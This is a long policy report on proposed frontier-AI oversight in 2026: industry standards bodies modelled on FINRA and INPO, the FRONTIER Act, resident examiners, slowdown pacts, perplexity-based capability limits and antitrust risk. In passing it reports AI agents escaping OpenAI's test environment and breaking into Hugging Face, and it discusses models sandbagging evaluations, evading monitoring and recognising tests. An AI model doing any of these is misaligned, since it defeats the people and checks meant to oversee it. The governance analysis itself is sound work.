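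Even in a document of 400 words, the companies could have banned auditors from auditing controls they helped to design and required a summary of the findings to be published. The best argument for a short text is flexibility, since a detailed list of required controls would soon be out of date. That argument doesn't apply to the rules for auditors, because rules like these would suit next year's models as well as this year's.

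## Plans for a permanent body to set and enforce standards

The auditors that developers hire under the White House accord will have no common standard to apply, and no public body will have certified them. Several proposals from 2026 would create a permanent institution to fill these gaps. Some call for an organisation that the AI industry pays for and largely runs, while others call for a government agency that can stop a release.

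### Hassabis's standards body

The best-known industry proposal is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed an American standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. Industry would provide most of the funding, since the body would need highly paid researchers and enough computing power to test models on a large scale.

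The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not the public could download it. The European and Californian laws instead classify models by how much computation was used to train them. Benchmarks more directly measure what a model can do, which is what matters, but a developer can deliberately lower a test score more easily than it can hide a huge training run. Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of being called a Frontier Lab.

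These labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It could also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its restrictions. Developers would help write the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers.

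Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The plan starts as self-regulation and ends close to licensing. Hassabis thinks the second stage "could quickly follow" the first, but he doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were reliable, or by when, so a company that disliked them could keep arguing that they weren't ready.

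Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a week, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described his talks with the Trump administration as "very positive" and said he hoped to have the body working by the end of the year. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that three days after the essay came out, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

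### The model from Wall Street

Both plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches each day's trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit that lives on its members' fees, but it works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its power over a broker builds up in four steps:

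1. **Membership.** Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one.
2. **Rules.** FINRA drafts its own rules, but important changes need the SEC's approval after a period for public comment. The SEC can also rewrite them.
3. **Inspection.** FINRA's examiners can demand documents and testimony from any member. FINRA can punish a firm for refusing.
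4. **Punishment.** FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Expulsion is a serious threat to brokers only because the law bars non-members from serving the public. A developer expelled from a voluntary association could keep selling its models.

FINRA also needs SEC oversight for legal reasons. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought the Constitution probably does not let a private organisation use federal law to put a company out of business on its own authority. An AI standards body with similar powers would face the same challenge if no agency supervised it.

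Even with all these powers, FINRA can miss major fraud. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, yet neither FINRA nor the SEC caught his Ponzi scheme, one of the largest frauds in history, before it collapsed in 2008.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, as AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

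Most of what is publicly known about the authority comes from The Information's anonymous sources. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), published by a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest summary of their account. The authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made, which could help a great deal because many of those promises are vague.

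The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The American government's testing institute, then known as CAISI, already tested some models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

The group was also still considering leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were candidates for scientific adviser. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR reviews developers' safety claims, and Christiano has a formal tie to one of the founders. If either took the job, the authority would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

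### Why federal oversight fell away

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted to build the body together with the government, and the White House drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the plan, according to 李. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft did not win enough support within the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

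Zuckerberg and Huang went on to shape the White House accord, which both signed five days after The Information's report. Developers can now agree on shared standards through the authority that three of them are planning or through the regular meetings that all six signatories promised to hold. If Meta prefers looser standards, it can press for them in the meetings without joining the authority.

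Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers "have not been set out". Its membership is also unclear. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the authority's standards might cover them later if their models become capable enough. It is hard to see how the authority could enforce its standards on a company that never agreed to them.

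### What nuclear power companies did after Three Mile Island

A second precedent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has less legal power than FINRA and is closer to what the three developers are planning. American power companies founded INPO in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that an accident at one badly run plant would turn the public against all the others.

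INPO sends a team to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch people at work. INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grades, but it shares them among the chief executives of its member companies, so the head of a poorly run plant faces pressure from peers.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine anybody or close a plant. Plants take its grades seriously partly because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs money. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant down.

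The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania needed both the Commission and INPO. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO, which understood the management well enough to explain what had gone wrong, then pressed the company's board to replace it, and the top executives left.

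| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Voluntary, but every American operator belongs | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Its members; a federal agency sets separate legal minimums | No government role planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Higher insurance premiums, pressure from peers | Not set out |
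| Government power behind it | SEC and the courts | An agency that can close a plant | None planned |

AI developers share the nuclear companies' main motive, because a disaster at one company would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But American power companies mostly served their own regions and had little to lose by showing each other how they worked. OpenAI would be unlikely to welcome Google engineers to inspect an unreleased model. The authority could hire its own inspectors, but they would know the latest systems less well than the people who build them.

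### Can an industry body do without the power to compel?

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, also criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. Stan reported both remarks a few days after the news of the planned authority. A voluntary body has the least power over the companies that most need it, because developers that already test carefully would join, while a careless one could stay out or leave after a bad result.

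Defenders can answer that legal powers may come later, and FINRA's history partly supports this. Its predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939, but Congress did not require all brokers to join such an association until 1983. That 44-year wait is a discouraging precedent for an industry whose leaders expect human-level AI within a few years. FINRA's predecessor also had a government regulator, the SEC, overseeing it from the start.

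Big customers could put some pressure on developers to join in the meantime. The federal government could easily buy only from developers that met the authority's standards, which would make staying out expensive. Insurers could tie premiums to safety performance, as the nuclear industry's insurer does, though they have far less experience with AI to use in setting prices.

Another objection is that the founders might use the authority against competitors. The authority would decide which models need evaluation and what counts as passing, and some people in the industry worry that developers of open models would have trouble taking part in those decisions. Hassabis's proposal would help by including open-source representatives on the board, but it is not clear whether the authority will include them.

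李 relays a more basic doubt from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the three companies and Microsoft founded earlier. In this person's view, companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to show that they are responding to a risk, without doing much about it. The authority would have to do something the Forum does not, such as publishing the name of a developer that failed a test. A founding company may find that hard to accept when its own model fails.

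### Amodei's aviation model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted government power behind the standards from the beginning. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. A qualified third party would have to test every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

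The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed the private version in 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". Developers would also have to protect their model weights to a high standard and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

Amodei had previously asked for much less. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which would at least produce evidence. Amodei changed his position after the company's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models can threaten cybersecurity on a national scale. He thinks even stricter rules may be necessary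 if AI becomes more like nuclear material than aircraft.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) sums up the disagreement between Amodei and Hassabis as an "FAA for AI" against a "FINRA for AI". Their proposals are closer than those labels suggest. Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) reports that both men, along with OpenAI's Sam Altman, want outside tests before release, a body led by the United States, and rules for only the most capable models. But Amodei's agency could block models from the start, while Hassabis's body would have to earn that power. The authority that the two men's companies are now planning would have no way to gain it.

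OpenAI has moved towards Amodei's position. It had published a blueprint for a federal framework in which a government evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected to this in June. By 10 September, after its own models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules with "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

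### Microsoft's call for mandatory tests

Microsoft's leaders endorsed Hassabis's industry body in July, and by December the company wanted a law. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for testing by the developer, by qualified outsiders and, for the most advanced models, by the government. The government's tests would be compulsory and take place before release.

Microsoft also wants limits on AI that does AI research with little human direction, and these limits would tighten as the systems became more capable and independent. It asks legislators to give governments emergency powers in advance. Officials could first demand information or extra safeguards, then restrict a developer's access to computing power if necessary.

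Microsoft proposes that governments and industry design the rules together. Governments would build on the practices that industry has already developed and involve its experts from the start, but keep the final say over requirements and major decisions. This arrangement would address the complaint that officials know too little, and would also give developers a large part in shaping the tests.

Microsoft has its own interests in the plan, because the strictest duty would fall on models that define the frontier, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest of those. But Microsoft also asks for identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and it would have to carry out those checks itself as one of the largest suppliers.

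### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had released an earlier draft in June. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Larger developers would have greater duties.

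| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted report |
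| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

Unlike an auditor under the accord, a verifier would judge not only whether a company's safeguards work as intended but also whether they are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is far weaker than the 2023 open letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It is also hard to apply, since a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

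A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that defied such an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. The limit for most other breaches would be $1 million a day, compared with California's limit of $1 million for the whole violation.

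The bill would also close the gap that let OpenAI avoid reporting the Hugging Face break-in to California, by requiring developers to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, three of the four triggers for a report involve no harm, and the deadline for reports fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

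The FAA must certify a new airliner design before it can carry passengers, but the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release an AI model without passing any government test. Officials could step in only once they believed that a catastrophe was imminent, and by then people might already have copied or misused the model.

### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper from November 2026, would give government a larger role in day-to-day supervision. It names no author or sponsor, so it is unclear which members of Congress, if any, support it. It is separate from the framework of six principles that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

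The paper proposes a common hazard scale for AI. The Department of Energy already sorts nuclear facilities by how much harm an accident could do, and biological laboratories work at four safety levels, each with its own precautions. Within six months, federal agencies would draw up similar levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could then compare two companies' models and ask why one had weaker protection.

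Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and bank supervisors keep teams at the largest banks. The AI examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during development. Before the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July, an examiner there could have asked how well the company had sealed it off. An outside auditor who visits once a year would probably learn of the problem only after the escape.

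Examiners who spend years inside one company can start to see its problems the way its managers do. Bank supervisors rotate their staff partly for this reason. The paper's proposal would limit examiners to national security and keep them out of business decisions and content moderation, which should make it harder for an administration to use them against a company whose politics it dislikes.

The paper also proposes penalties for suppliers of military AI that knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings. Legal protections designed for traditional weapons makers can currently shield AI companies when their models fail.

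The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise starts with binding federal standards and government examiners. Private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers from the start, and the government would report each year on whether they remained independent. ARI's order is safer if the few firms now able to do the work depend on developers for business, but the bill's approach is quicker if the government can't hire enough examiners.

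### Too slow, or too political?

The strongest practical objection to a government regulator is that nobody yet knows how to do much of its job. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about OpenAI's blueprint, whose main requirements relied on test methods and certified assessors that did not exist. Developing the methods and certifying the assessors would take several years. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so even if Congress had passed it in late July 2026, the rules might not have appeared until late January 2027. Leading developers released several generations of models in that time.

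The shortage of reliable tests is a weaker argument for self-regulation than it first appears, because an industry body would face the same shortage. Such a body's main advantage is that it can replace a bad test within a week, while an agency may need months of public consultation. The usual remedy is to put only the duties in the statute and let specialists update the tests. The plans from Hassabis, Amodei and Microsoft would all allow this.

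The other worry is that politicians would abuse the power to block a model. A future administration could use an order like the one against Anthropic in June to punish a company for its politics. Amodei acknowledges this danger and wants safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The FRONTIER Act would provide some by requiring the secretary to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. A court could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy.

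The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably prevent a repeat of what happened in June on those grounds. The government has already shown that it can stop a release without a regulator, so developers who fear political interference have reason to want a law with clear limits.

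### Why Congress has not acted

Lawmakers have proposed several bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that House members introduced a "kill switch" bill after the Hugging Face break-in, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

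On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. By early December, no frontier AI bill had become law.

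A large part of the problem is that the Senate draft would override state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Supporters of strong regulation could therefore lose existing state laws in return for a federal one that a later Congress might weaken. A coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause rejected this bargain in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026). The groups wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, with standards that the government sets and enforces.

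The White House has been another obstacle. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, describes its opposition to regulating AI as "steadfast". Republicans who backed a strong bill would have defied their own president shortly before the November elections. Some have since become more willing to work on the issue. A House caucus on AI safety launched on 19 November, and seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans.

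In *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, blames Republicans: "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." Republicans did control both chambers in 2026, but her account leaves out the Republicans who worked on bipartisan bills, and the disagreement over state laws does not follow party lines neatly. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

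## Proposals to slow or limit development by agreement

While Congress has failed to pass a law, several developers have suggested slowing down together. Earlier, in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

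### Why one company finds it hard to slow down alone

In this made-up example, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down over the next three months. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

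A promise to slow down doesn't change a company's incentives, but a penalty for breaking it can. If racing always gains a company 1 point more than slowing down, any penalty above 1 point makes slowing down the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2 points.

Verification can deter cheating even without a penalty if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the agreement lasts four quarters, and a company that catches the other cheating races for the rest of the year. Each company earns 3 per quarter while both keep the agreement, a cheater earns 4 per quarter until it is caught, and each earns 1 per quarter once both are racing. Keeping the agreement all year earns 12. Cheating from the start earns 7 (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) if the other company finds out after one quarter, but 13 (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) if it takes three, so inspectors have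 to detect cheating quickly.

An agreement that companies keep because they fear retaliation breaks down if everyone knows which quarter is the last, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. A company that expects its rival to cheat in that quarter has a reason to cheat earlier. AI companies could face this problem if they think the first to build some very powerful system will win permanently.

If A fears that racing could cause a disaster that would ruin A as well, racing while B slows down might be worth only 2 to A. A would then rather slow down as long as B does, so good evidence that B is slowing down would be enough to persuade A to do the same.

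### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also worried about the Hugging Face break-in, and thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

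Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
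2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips the others train on, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. Both companies may still have been sincere, since a company willing to slow down with its rivals has reason to race until it can verify that they are slowing down too.

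In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf doubted that the industry should set its own pace at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could protect the leader's position, depending on its form. A fixed limit on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, while an equal delay for everyone would roughly preserve the ranking.

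By the end of November, Anthropic had also, on its own, delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

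Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law requiring other companies to wait 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could extend. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the training delay will make very little difference on its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The waiting periods would do more if companies kept to them throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development:

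| Milestone | Median delay from a 14-day wait | Median delay from a 60–90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are very uncertain, and because they come from one forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

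Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can cost Anthropic a lot of business without delaying dangerous AI by much. Even the 126 days from a 60-day wait are well short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the approach is far too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Lifland sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for longer ones, but he would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

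### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable models become, rather than how soon companies may use them. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, their reason is that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned.

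Such limits need a measure. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers take a passage the model hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens:

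perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* ), where *n* = *N*

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The logarithms add up to about −4.16, so the exponent is 4.16 / 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the exponent, which they call the loss or log-perplexity.

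In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural. Pachocki wants an industry standard to set the first limit and state what developers must achieve before they cross it. One possible condition is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

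A limit on computing power misses improvements that let developers train a better model with the same chips, but perplexity captures those made in pretraining. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around", according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

But companies can't simply compare their perplexity scores, because the scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2 predicts the word equally well, but its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any shared limit. Companies also test on different texts. An outside body could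 solve most of these problems by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal but said that loss alone would make a poor limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results.

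Models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Mowshowitz similarly found that loss in OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

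Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, with almost no downside. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

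Kaplan is right about loss on its own, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A limit on loss might still slow progress noticeably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open models have improved about half as fast at a given perplexity as they have overall. If closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would work harder on methods the limit doesn't restrict.

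Kaplan also wants developers to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure, especially if models recognise when they are being tested.

### When an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law

Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking the law, even if they do it for safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

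Safety is a poor defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought it harmful in their industry had to ask Congress for an exception.

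Governments have also brought antitrust cases against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. These cases concerned technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it. This difference matters morally, but after the engineers' case, American developers can't count on it in court.

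The antitrust risk of an agreement between companies depends on its details. Sharing a method for testing models is fairly safe, since each company still decides for itself when to release. A joint promise not to train a model past a certain perplexity until every company has better monitors is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Anthropic could delay its own training without any legal problem, because acting alone involves no deal with a competitor.

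Companies can also lawfully copy one another's delays, as long as each makes its own decision. But "we'll slow down if you do" is close to the definition of an agreement. This is a problem because two companies need conditional promises and shared information about future plans to escape the prisoner's dilemma.

The government could help in several ways:

- **A letter from the Justice Department.** Companies can describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to sue. A favourable answer reduces the risk but doesn't bind state attorneys general or private parties, who can sue for three times their losses.
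- **An agreement under the Defense Production Act.** This law lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would do. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies, but using it to slow production down would be new and open to challenge.
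- **A new statute.** Congress could exempt safety agreements that an agency approves and supervises. It could also simply impose a waiting period or a limit, and companies would then be obeying the law without having to agree on anything.

A president's informal approval does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said that this gave them no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had set. Signatories of the White House accord should therefore be careful about discussing release dates at their regular meetings, even if President Trump likes the accord. They can lobby Congress together for a law that slows them all down, since antitrust law generally doesn't cover joint requests to the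 government. American approval also wouldn't protect them in Europe, which has its own competition law.

### Competition with China and other reasons not to slow down

Critics of a slowdown usually raise competition with China first. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day waiting period delayed the leading American developers by about four months, and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the American developers could lose between a third and two-thirds of that lead.

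Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, shares this worry. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports his reply to critics of a partial slowdown, which is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down in other ways, mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. Amodei also wants to work with China on safety, and praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

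Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than the United States could wait alone, so the country needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

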